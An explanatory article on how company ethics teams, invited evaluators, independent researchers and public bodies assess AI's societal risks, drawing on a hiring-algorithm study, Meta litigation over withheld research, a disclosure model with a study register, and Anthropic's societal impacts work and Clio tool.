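# Company ethics teams and outside institutions in assessing AI's risks to society

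## Who assesses AI's effects on society, and what they assess

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ people to study and reduce the harm those systems may do. These internal ethics teams go by many names, such as responsible AI, preparedness or societal impacts. Some harm is visible in a single conversation, such as an insulting answer or a leaked phone number. Societal risk is possible harm that shows only across many people, companies or institutions, such as fewer young people finding work or readers losing trust in the news. Outside testers, academics, journalists and governments also study these risks, with different funding, access and powers.

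### Teams inside the company

Product review is the most routine of the internal tasks. Before a release, reviewers compare a product with the company's rules and approve it or ask for changes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for high-impact cases, between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same year the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. At that pace, reviewers can check products one at a time but have little time to examine the combined effects of thousands of them. At Google, a forum within Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves new models, and other reviewers handle the applications built on them, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Reviewers also use red teams, staff who attack their own company's systems to find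 failures. One Google red team completed over 350 such exercises in 2025.

A narrower group of specialists tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas in which a model could help cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. These areas exclude lost jobs, biased answers and distrust of the news. AGORA, a database of AI policies, records in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* that OpenAI formed a dedicated team for this testing in December 2023, with a Safety Advisory Group to oversee it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had spread the work across other teams, but OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders of all three areas report to its head of safety.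 The framework is still in force, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Other employees research societal impacts, often using usage records. Microsoft found, in aggregated and de-identified records of its Copilot assistant, that health questions dominate use on phones and that nearly one in five health conversations involve someone assessing their own symptoms. An outsider without the records could not have made that count. But the records cover only the use of Copilot, so Microsoft cannot tell from them whether those people went to a doctor or got better. Some employees study possible future effects. In September 2025, Google published a study of what might happen once AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, trade with one another faster than people can oversee them.

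Policy staff use the law to shape their company's internal rules, and they also try to influence future laws. Microsoft's policy staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the company's internal standard. Google uses its public policy pages to recommend its own AI principles as a guide for policy.

Ethics boards are committees that advise or decide on hard cases. They may include outsiders, but the best-known current examples are closely tied to management. Google's AGI Futures Council, which makes recommendations, consists of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Microsoft's president and another executive lead its Responsible AI Council.

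*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts for AI companies the way banks usually divide responsibility for managing risk. Product and research teams manage the risks they create, risk and compliance staff support and challenge those teams, and internal auditors report directly to the board of directors rather than through management. Schuett's sample organisation chart also includes an ethics board. A known weakness of the model is that risk staff may see only what the product teams choose to show them. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk in any industry, and no sign that the big technology companies had adopted it.

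A company pays everyone on its ethics team. Team members can see unreleased models, training data and usage records, which outsiders see only by invitation. They can delay a colleague's product if management has given them that power, but they cannot require anything of competitors.

### Outsiders

Invited evaluators are outside organisations that test a system by agreement with its maker. For example, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. The British government funds the institute, donors support the nonprofit evaluator METR, and commercial firms may charge the company they test. The agreement determines what an invited evaluator can see, and a few embedded evaluators now have nearly as much access as an employee. Invited evaluators have no power to compel anyone, and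 they seldom assess a system's effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed published evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar matters, but left out reports by the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

Unaffiliated researchers work without the company's permission. Universities, foundations, newspapers and civil society groups pay them. They can test any product on sale, interview the people it affects and use public statistics, but they can put pressure on a company only by publishing their findings. They tend to publish more detail on bias and harmful content than developers do. However, Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report authoritatively where training data came from, who moderated it and under what conditions, or what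 the computing cost.

Public bodies are funded by governments and include regulators, government AI institutes, statistics offices and international panels. Their powers vary. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination at work and can investigate an employer. A statistics office can survey households and firms nationwide, and in many countries firms must answer. An international panel can request information but cannot require anyone to provide it. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to two categories, because it is publicly funded but Google gave it early access to Gemini 3.

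### Model-level and society-level evaluation

These people's assessments fall into two broad classes. A model-level evaluation tests what a model does, without studying its use in the world. A society-level evaluation studies what happens to people and institutions once AI systems are in use.

The distinction follows a taxonomy by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, which has since become a chapter in an Oxford handbook (2025). They list seven categories that an evaluator can examine in a "base system", meaning one with no fixed application:

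- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance, where a system works less well for some groups
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

The last three concern how a company builds and runs a system more than how the system behaves, so testing the model's answers will not reveal them. Five more categories concern people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

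The methods change with the level. To measure disparate performance, a tester asks a model the same questions in several languages or dialects and compares the scores. To study trust in information, Solaiman and colleagues suggest repeated surveys in several countries. For the labour market, they propose tracking unemployment, pay for a given skill, divisions between economic classes, the cost of services, and which kinds of job appear and disappear. A developer can run the language test itself, but the labour-market variables depend on the decisions of thousands of employers and also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

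Society-level work is also less mature. Solaiman and colleagues found few case studies of it and no official standard for which impacts to evaluate or how. Reuel and colleagues, who use the same taxonomy, describe the two levels as dependent on each other. Measuring bias in a model's outputs can reveal a possible harm, but linking that bias to systematic discrimination requires studying society.

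### One example: screening job applicants

A company that sells a chatbot for screening job applications can test it for racial bias before release by submitting pairs of matched applications under names that suggest different races. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports such a test on fourteen language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. The direction of racial bias reversed across generations of models, and only one of the fourteen favoured names typical of white applicants. A company that relied on last year's result could therefore be wrong about which group this year's product favours, but a single company can repeat the test on its own model as often as it likes.

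It is harder to find out what happens when many employers use similar systems. The best evidence comes from an older kind of software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants through short online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. The company gave the researchers, who were academics, access to records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Their agreement protected pymetrics's proprietary information but gave the company no right to edit, restrict or veto the research.

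US regulators compare groups by an impact ratio, the share of one group that passes a selection divided by the share of the most successful group that passes. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant can prompt an investigation. Across all the pymetrics applications, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had reported a similar result, and an outside study that the company funded had found that the seven models it inspected were built to avoid such disparities. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each of the 1,746 positions separately, because US guidelines define discrimination job by job. About 10.6% of the positions they could assess fell short of the standard for Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of all applications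 from Black applicants. Pooling the positions had hidden this disparity, although the company's arithmetic was right. A tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could also pass a pooled test. The disparity may be more widespread than the researchers found, because most applicants did not state their race and positions with too few who did had to be dropped.

When employers use the same hiring model, it can also reject the same people everywhere, an effect that does not appear in any one employer's records. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected twice. If both use the same model, the figure is 40%. In the pymetrics records, 4% of those who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers also ran a sample of applicants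 through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

It is less certain that the shared vendor caused the excess. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent invented résumés to 108 large American companies, and those rejections did look independent. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ, and weak candidates would collect many rejections even from employers that shared no vendor. Separating the vendor's effect from differences among applicants would require records of the same real people across several vendors. The pymetrics records also stop at the recommendation, so they don't show whether the people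 it turned down stayed out of work. Finding that out would require employment data from the whole labour market, which no vendor holds.

### Measuring, judging and acting

Even a perfect measurement of an effect would not settle whether the effect is acceptable. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared hiring algorithms exclude more people in the sense that matters. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A shared algorithm only changes who those ten are. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to detect and correct in one system than in many. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has argued that a person screened out by every employer's software can reasonably object if a cheap alternative would give more people a hearing. More data would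 not settle this disagreement, which is about whether human consideration has value for someone who does not get the job. Evidence could, however, test Hedden and Raghavan's assumption that the number of jobs is fixed.

The four-fifths rule is a judgement by regulators that governments can revise. A 2025 presidential order put the legal theory behind it under scrutiny. If that theory is rejected, the same ratios in the pymetrics records will have a different legal meaning.

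Acting is a third task, and someone else again may be responsible for it. The vendor could retrain its models, an employer could change vendors, or a city could rewrite its audit rules. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators and auditors to measure each position separately, while New York City's guidance for audits of hiring software lets a vendor pool data from several employers. A company can easily combine the three tasks. Microsoft describes one process in which staff measure risks, reduce them to "an acceptable level" and review the release, so the company that measures also decides what is acceptable. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which companies describe their safeguards, Microsoft promises to pause development if it finds a severe risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, but Microsoft itself decides whether it has found one.

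### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should do which task, and hold broadly three positions. Some think a company is unfit to judge its own effect on society, because it earns money from the product and sees little beyond its own users. Others would keep most of the assessment inside the company, close to the data and the engineers who can change the system. A third group would have companies supply what only they can measure, outsiders check it and study the wider effects, and public authorities decide what is acceptable. Much of the disagreement is about five questions of fact: whether internal teams keep their independence and influence; whether companies report findings that count against them; what company data can show about jobs and mental health; how independent evaluators remain once a company has given them access; and what laws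 and public bodies require, and what those bodies can find out.

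## Why a company may be unable to judge its own effect on society

People who want outsiders to assess AI's effects on society argue that AI companies should not judge themselves, just as companies do not audit their own accounts and drug makers do not approve their own drugs. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which proposes automated tests built on the judgement of independent professionals, makes this comparison. It calls several companies' evaluations of their own models sophisticated and transparent, but does not accept them as credible because each company is evaluating itself.

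Drug makers usually run the trials on which approval depends, and regulators judge the results. Comparing AI with drugs therefore supports giving someone outside the AI company the final decision, but the company could still measure its own effect on society. Anyone who also distrusts the company's measurements has to explain what inside the company makes them unreliable.

A company can misjudge its effect on society without anyone being dishonest. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, a former Meta executive who oversaw responsible innovation testified that Mark Zuckerberg had shut out her views on the harm that cosmetic-surgery filters do to teenagers. She also said that Meta's employees generally mean well about users' safety. Many of the examples below come from Meta because lawsuits have forced it to hand over internal documents. They concern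 social media, so they show how a technology company can go wrong, but not how often AI companies do.

### Money, jobs and products

Ethics staff depend on their employer for their salaries and research budgets, so managers can influence the results by choosing which questions to fund. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs grew to 66%. These are shares of a changing total, so they do not show how many ethicists lost their jobs. A compliance engineer may also prevent more harm than an ethicist on a short advisory contract. But compliance engineers mostly carry out requirements that someone else has set, and Donig worries that few people now have the job of asking which systems a company should build.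 Several companies have also dissolved or moved whole ethics teams.

Companies also organize this work around their products. A team assigned to a chatbot tests the chatbot, and nobody at the company is responsible for studying the effect on a local newspaper that loses readers to it. OpenAI's preparedness staff could do their job perfectly and never study unemployment, which is outside their three areas. When Reuel and colleagues asked people why companies run evaluations, the answers included legal compliance and a wish to reduce the company's exposure to risk. One interviewee said that evaluations let a company decide "based on their risk tolerance", but the public may tolerate less risk than the company does. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on accountability for algorithms, argues that documentation has the same problem, because the harms that developers worry about are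 only some of those that matter to the public.

Most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Suppose a new feature will earn a company $10 million a year and cost people who never use it $30 million in lost income. If complaints and bad press cost the company $1 million, a careful analysis of its own costs and benefits will still favour release by $9 million, because the company does not bear the other $29 million. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may also avoid studying or publicising harm when the findings could reduce sales or invite regulation.

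Courts and regulators can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A company that expects such a bill has a strong reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to be careful about what its employees write down.

### Findings as evidence

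In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a court relied on Ford's own cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about dangers in the Pinto's fuel system. In 2000, another court allowed a manufacturer's internal study of breast implants as evidence that it had notice of the risks. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites both cases as precedents for AI, and adds that the risk scores some AI systems generate about their own outputs could also be used in court.

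Companies can have legal reasons to avoid investigating or documenting the harm they may cause. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal guide warning businesses that an engineer's well-meant email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that if a claimant must prove a developer was reckless, the developer may try to avoid liability by not examining its model's output. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence.

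For example, in July 2023 designers at Instagram, which Meta owns, prepared a presentation on teenagers' safety. Their figures showed that the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was disproportionately young, two and a half times bigger for teens than for adults. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, a company lawyer told them to remove such figures to "limit" the exposure of Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, to the information. The director of product design testified that nobody had told him to hide data from leadership before. But he was allowed to give Instagram's leaders the figures orally, and the presentation linked to reports that contained them. He credited the presentation with leading to Instagram's restricted accounts for teenagers. Mosseri said he had not known of the instruction and that lawyers review such documents for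 accuracy. Instagram's leaders may therefore have received the information anyway, though in a form that leaves less of a record.

Internal documents were also very important in two other trials that Meta lost in 2026, in New Mexico and California. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* concludes that the plaintiffs won those cases in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* raised the concern that companies may decide it is safer not to do the research. That is a prediction, and companies also have legal reasons to do the research. A company can be liable for dangers it should have foreseen, whether or not it looked for them, and under strict liability a claimant need not prove fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear energy and other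 risky industries, found that transparency reduced the liability of responsible developers. Whether the law discourages research therefore depends on how it treats companies that choose not to do it.

### Who decides what to publish

A company's managers decide whether anyone outside will read its research. In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook, in a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. School districts suing Meta allege that the company then shut the research down, as Insurance Journal reported in *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence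 of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

The method may well have been flawed, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. But a manager will look harder for flaws in an unwelcome result than in a welcome one, and may do so sincerely. Outsiders cannot judge whether a study was weak or merely unwelcome if they cannot read it. A Meta analyst gave another honest reason for keeping research private when he told a jury that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders, in the words of Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. OpenAI's economists also work for a company with a stake in their findings about jobs.

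### What one company cannot see or settle

Some limits would remain even if a company funded its researchers generously and published everything they wrote. No company sees its rivals' data. Microsoft can count health questions to Copilot, but not the questions the same people ask ChatGPT the next day. A developer may not even have the data to calculate its own environmental impact. Electricity use depends partly on where a data centre is, and an interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers will not disclose even their data centres' zip codes.

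Finally, a company may lack the authority to judge its effects even when it can measure them. Suppose an image generator costs illustrators a third of their income and gives thousands of small businesses cheap pictures. An economist at the company might measure both effects accurately, but the illustrators never gave her or her managers the right to decide for them whether the exchange is fair. The philosopher Daniela Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, accuses large technology companies of turning political questions into technical ones and so escaping democratic control. The technologist Robin Berjon describes a version of this that need not be deliberate, which he calls "ethicswishing", the belief that a commitment to ethics and an understanding of technology are enough to qualify someone to make such judgements. Conscientious technologists can easily make this mistake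 because they have both the commitment and the understanding.

### What people can conclude from silence

Selective disclosure means publishing welcome findings and withholding unwelcome ones. One might expect the public to see through it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers will assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable, and the economist Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

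CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* describes a process that economists call unravelling. Suppose every AI company has measured the harm its product does, and everyone knows it has. The company with the best result publishes it. People then know that none of the silent companies has the best result, so the company in second place gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to each company in turn until only the one with the worst result is silent, and everyone can work out why. Unravelling requires that publishing costs little and that people can check what a company publishes.

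Pressure on a company to disclose information also depends on people knowing that the information exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers often keep quiet about what they know because outsiders may be unsure whether the managers know anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He reports the results only when they show high quality, so when he says nothing, buyers cannot tell whether the tests showed low quality or were inconclusive.

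The same thing can happen with AI products. Take 200 of them, half of which do high harm and half low. Each product's maker runs a study with probability *p*, the study always gives the right answer, and the company publishes only low-harm results. If *p* is 0.6, companies study 120 of the products. They publish the 60 low-harm results and withhold the 60 high-harm ones. Nobody studies the other 80 products, of which 40 do high harm. An outsider therefore sees 140 products with no published result, and 100 of them, or 71%, do high harm. The general formula is:

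probability of high harm after silence = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5*p*)

The numerator, 0.5, is the share of products that do high harm, and companies stay silent about all of them. The denominator is the share of all products that companies stay silent about, which includes every product except the low-harm ones they have studied.

| Chance that a company runs a study (*p*) | Products with a published result | Silent products | Share of silent products that do high harm |
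|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 190 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 140 | 71% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

When studies are rare, a company's silence about a product raises the estimated risk only from 50% to 53%, but when every company runs one, silence implies that the result was bad. A company that withholds bad results therefore benefits if people underestimate how much research it does. If companies study 60% of products but the public believes they study 10%, people will put the risk from a product with no published results at 53% when it is 71%.

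### A public register of studies

A public register could remove much of this ambiguity. Before starting an internal study, a company would register the question and the method, and it would add the result later. Medical researchers already register many clinical trials this way. In the example with *p* at 0.6, the register would divide the 140 products with no published result into two groups. Sixty would have a registered study, and people could conclude that all sixty do high harm, so companies would gain nothing by withholding those results. The other eighty would have no study, and the estimate for them would stay at 50%.

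However, the example holds *p* fixed, and a register might lower it. Suppose that a company wants people to think its product does little harm, and that people believe *p* is 0.6. Without a register, a company that runs no study faces an estimate of 71%. If it runs one in secret, it has an even chance of a good result, which it publishes to bring the estimate down to zero. Otherwise it keeps quiet and the estimate is 71%. The average is about 36%, so the company benefits from secret research. With a register, people learn the result either way and the average is 50%, the same as if the company ran no study. If a written finding also carries even a small legal risk, the company does better not to run the study.

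A register would therefore work best together with a duty to carry out certain studies. Casper and colleagues propose that governments require developers of the most advanced systems to assess risks internally, monitor effects after release and report on both, in full to the authorities and in redacted form to the public. Courts could also compare a defendant's records with those of similar companies, which would expose a company that had chosen not to investigate. The proposal concerns reports more than a list of studies under way, but it addresses the weakness of a register alone.

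Real studies are also less clear-cut than the example, because they can be wrong and a company may have a good scientific reason for abandoning one. If Meta had registered the design of Project Mercury in advance, outsiders could at least have judged whether the method was as poor as the company later said. Companies may also disagree with the public about which results are bad, and members of the public may disagree with each other. A finding that a chatbot makes its users more conservative would please some readers and alarm others, and a company that cannot predict the reaction may prefer to say nothing. It is also hard to say when an internal study begins. A clinical trial has to recruit patients, but an analyst with access to usage records can run a query in an afternoon, look at the result and only then decide whether to register it as a study.

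A register would do little to stop a company from misleading people with true statements. In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a feature that suggests a pause after a set time. Around then, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of the people who used it kept it on. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, and Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed this, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). He said the figure had become "entirely moot" by late 2024, when Instagram turned the feature on by default for teenagers. A parent who read the post in 2021 would still have been misled. To prevent that, a company would have to publish how many people used the feature as well as how many of them kept it on.

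### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing" that means advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it. They often cite the external advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help apply its AI principles. Its members were to be unpaid, meet four times a year and give advice that Google could ignore. Google dissolved it after nine days amid protests about who was on it. Tafani goes further, arguing that work on fair algorithms and on giving AI good values is itself a distraction that helps companies avoid legal regulation.

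Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use the language of ethics to argue against regulation. But she thinks many critics have overreacted by equating ethics with company boards and voluntary principles, and so dismissing moral philosophy too. She calls this "ethics bashing". Bietti would keep ethics as a way of thinking through competing policies, including whether to regulate. Critics need this kind of thinking too, because anyone who says Meta wronged teenagers by withholding a study is making a moral claim and has to be able to defend it.

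The charge of ethics-washing is also too easy to make. If a company is negligent without ethicists and ethics-washing with them, neither choice can count in its favour. A fair test would look at conduct, such as whether the ethics staff have ever stopped or changed a product that managers wanted to release. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, raises a different objection, that criticism of AI can let the rest of us avoid responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems have absorbed. He is right that users and voters share some of that responsibility, but they are poorly placed to act on it while the company holds most of the evidence.

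The structural argument holds even if the accusation of ethics washing is false, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A company with sincere managers would still lack its rivals' data.

### Outsiders with the same problems

If the problem is money and access, it should also affect outsiders who depend on companies for either. Financial auditing, which critics of self-assessment often use as a comparison, is an example. Companies usually pay their own auditors, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The law helps by requiring many companies to have an audit and setting rules for auditors. AI evaluators generally have less protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they depend on companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding.

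A company can limit an outside evaluator's questions by contract, much as it can limit those of its own staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that if evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, evaluators will serve the developers' purposes rather than wider ones. An evaluator invited by one company also does not gain access to another company's data. A company that fears legal trouble from its own written findings has at least as much reason to fear it from an outsider's.

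A company's control over publication is easier to fix than its control over access. Pymetrics, a hiring vendor, gave up any veto over publishing what academics found in its records, but the academics still needed the company's permission to examine them.

Researchers who never ask permission avoid most of these conflicts, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, and that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Academics may have financial ties too. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. They also found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had business affiliations that the article did not disclose.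 An author with such ties may still be right, but readers need to know about them, just as they need to know when a researcher works for an AI company.

No private outsider, however independent, has the authority to decide what the illustrators should give up for the small businesses. Elected governments and the bodies they set up have a better claim to that authority, and some can also demand data from every company at once. But *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* observes that regulators, who can require an evaluation, seldom have the expertise to design one.

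## The case for assessing these effects inside the company

Many of the people who know how to evaluate AI systems work for the companies that build them. They can test a model months before its release, study records of how people use it afterwards, and ask the engineers to change it. Supporters of internal ethics teams argue that nobody outside can do all of this. They add that a company can protect its researchers well enough for them to report what they find, even when managers would rather they didn't.

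### What employees can see and change

A researcher at a company building a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren might suspect that it gives away answers too readily for them to learn much. She could test an unfinished version, ask the engineers which training examples reward quick answers, and have them train a second version without those examples. If children learned more from the second version, the company could release that one. A university researcher would normally see only the finished product. He might show that children learned little from it, but he could not tell which part of the training was responsible, and by then thousands of schools might be using it.

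Academic research also tends to describe products that have since changed. The pymetrics study appeared four years after its records ended. A company can test every new version of its model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took two years to release its first commercial model and three more to build models that can find severe security flaws in software. In March 2026 it predicted far more dramatic progress over the following two years. Even a company can't yet measure effects that take a long time to appear, such as whether children who learn with a chatbot will write well at 25.

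Employees also know more than outsiders do about how a system was built. Schuett points out that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive material such as unfinished research, and that an outside audit usually covers a single point in time. He concludes that outside audits should supplement internal ones, not replace them.

An AI company may be an early example of how its products change work. Anthropic (2026) reports early evidence that jobs such as software engineering are changing radically, and says its own internal economy is starting to shift. Outside economists would have to wait for such changes to appear in official statistics. But changes at a company full of AI engineers are a poor guide to what will happen in a hospital or an insurance office.

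### Anthropic's societal impacts team

Late in 2025, Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees, nine of them on its societal impacts team, according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*. The team studied how people use AI and how it may affect mental health, jobs and elections. Its leader, Deep Ganguli, said he wanted to find "inconvenient truths" that technology companies have reasons not to publicise, and to share them with Anthropic's leaders and everyone else. His remarks come from a profile in The Verge and are reproduced in beSpacific's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. The profile found no direct equivalent of the team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors, whose safety teams concentrated on more direct harm, such as scams and biological weapons.

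Ganguli thinks candour is good for the company too, because it "builds us trust with the public, with policymakers". The summary of the Decoder with Nilay Patel episode *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025) similarly describes Anthropic's reputation for safety as sincere but also useful for attracting businesses and governments as customers. If that is right, a company that sells trustworthiness can gain commercially from publishing bad news, and has more to lose if someone catches it hiding any.

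Ganguli's argument is much stronger for findings about chatbots in general than for findings about Claude in particular. A finding that chatbots weaken critical thinking would hurt Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic, and its openness might win it customers. But Anthropic would lose customers if it published a finding that Claude weakens critical thinking more than other chatbots do.

The podcast summary also reports that the team struggled to get its findings to influence Anthropic's products. On its own page, the team says it acts on what it learns by changing Claude's behaviour, creating new evaluations and improving products, though the page gives no count of these changes. Both accounts may be true, since a team can succeed with some findings and fail with others. The ability to change the product is one of the main advantages employees have over outsiders, and Anthropic could show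 how often they use it by listing what it changed as a result of each study.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic combined its societal impacts team, its economists and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, into the Anthropic Institute. The new group had about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Co-founder Jack Clark leads it as Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic's launch announcement said that the Institute has "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and promised to report candidly on what it learns. One of its first hires was Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Her job is to connect the economists' work to model training, which could allow findings about jobs to influence the design of Claude.

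Anthropic announced a larger public policy team at the same time and was about to open its first office in Washington. Sarah Heck leads the policy staff, who promote the company's views on matters such as export controls and infrastructure investment. The two groups have different leaders and jobs, but a senator who hears about job losses from one and export controls from the other may find it hard to treat the first as disinterested. Anthropic also had unusually urgent business with the government that month because it was suing 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President over its classification as a supply chain risk, The Decoder reported.

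Two months later the Institute published its research agenda. Several of the questions are about society as a whole. One is whether people's beliefs and writing styles change if much of the population consults the same few models. Another is where the next generation of experts will come from if AI does the work on which junior lawyers and analysts now learn. Anthropic also promised more frequent data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work, and more detail on how much AI has sped up its own research. Outsiders cannot measure that speedup themselves.

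According to the agenda, the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, for example, drew on its researchers' analyses of cyber threats and affected how the company releases technology.

The Institute's teams have published a good deal in 2026. They invited Claude users to be interviewed about their hopes and fears about AI, and nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). No university could have reached those people so easily. But they were all Claude users who chose to answer, so they would not include, for example, an illustrator who lost her income to AI and refuses to use it.

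In another study, the societal impacts team analysed millions of interactions to learn how much freedom people give AI agents and whether they give more with experience. Anthropic's *Economics* page lists a set of scenarios for the future economy and an experiment in which agents traded on people's behalf. Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic and David Roodman, an independent researcher, reviewed the evidence on retraining programmes for workers. That review did not need a company's private records, but it may help workers as much as anything on the list.

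### How Clio works

The records of what people say to Claude are useful only if someone can analyse them. Reading millions of private conversations would take too long and would be a gross invasion of privacy. In December 2024 Anthropic described a tool called Clio, which uses Claude to summarise conversations in bulk so that researchers can see patterns without reading the conversations themselves. It works in five steps:

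1. Clio takes a sample of conversations, and Claude answers a question about each, such as what the user wanted to do. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "fix an error in my code" ends up close to "find out why my program crashes". A standard algorithm then groups the answers that lie close together.
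3. Claude looks at some of the answers in each group, compares them with answers from nearby groups, and writes a title and a short description.
4. The software discards groups that contain too few people, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, which researchers can browse. A researcher might learn that a certain share of conversations are about freelancers' taxes, but would not see any freelancer's question.

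Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it identified the right topics about 94% of the time. Real conversations are messier, so its accuracy on them may be lower. Clio also helped staff find a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Any one of those conversations might have looked harmless, and only a company that held the records of all the accounts could see the pattern across them.

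### What Clio can miss

Clio is much better at finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. Suppose one conversation in 200,000 involves a new kind of blackmail. A sample of a million conversations will contain about five, and a rule that protects privacy by discarding any group with fewer than a hundred people will remove them.

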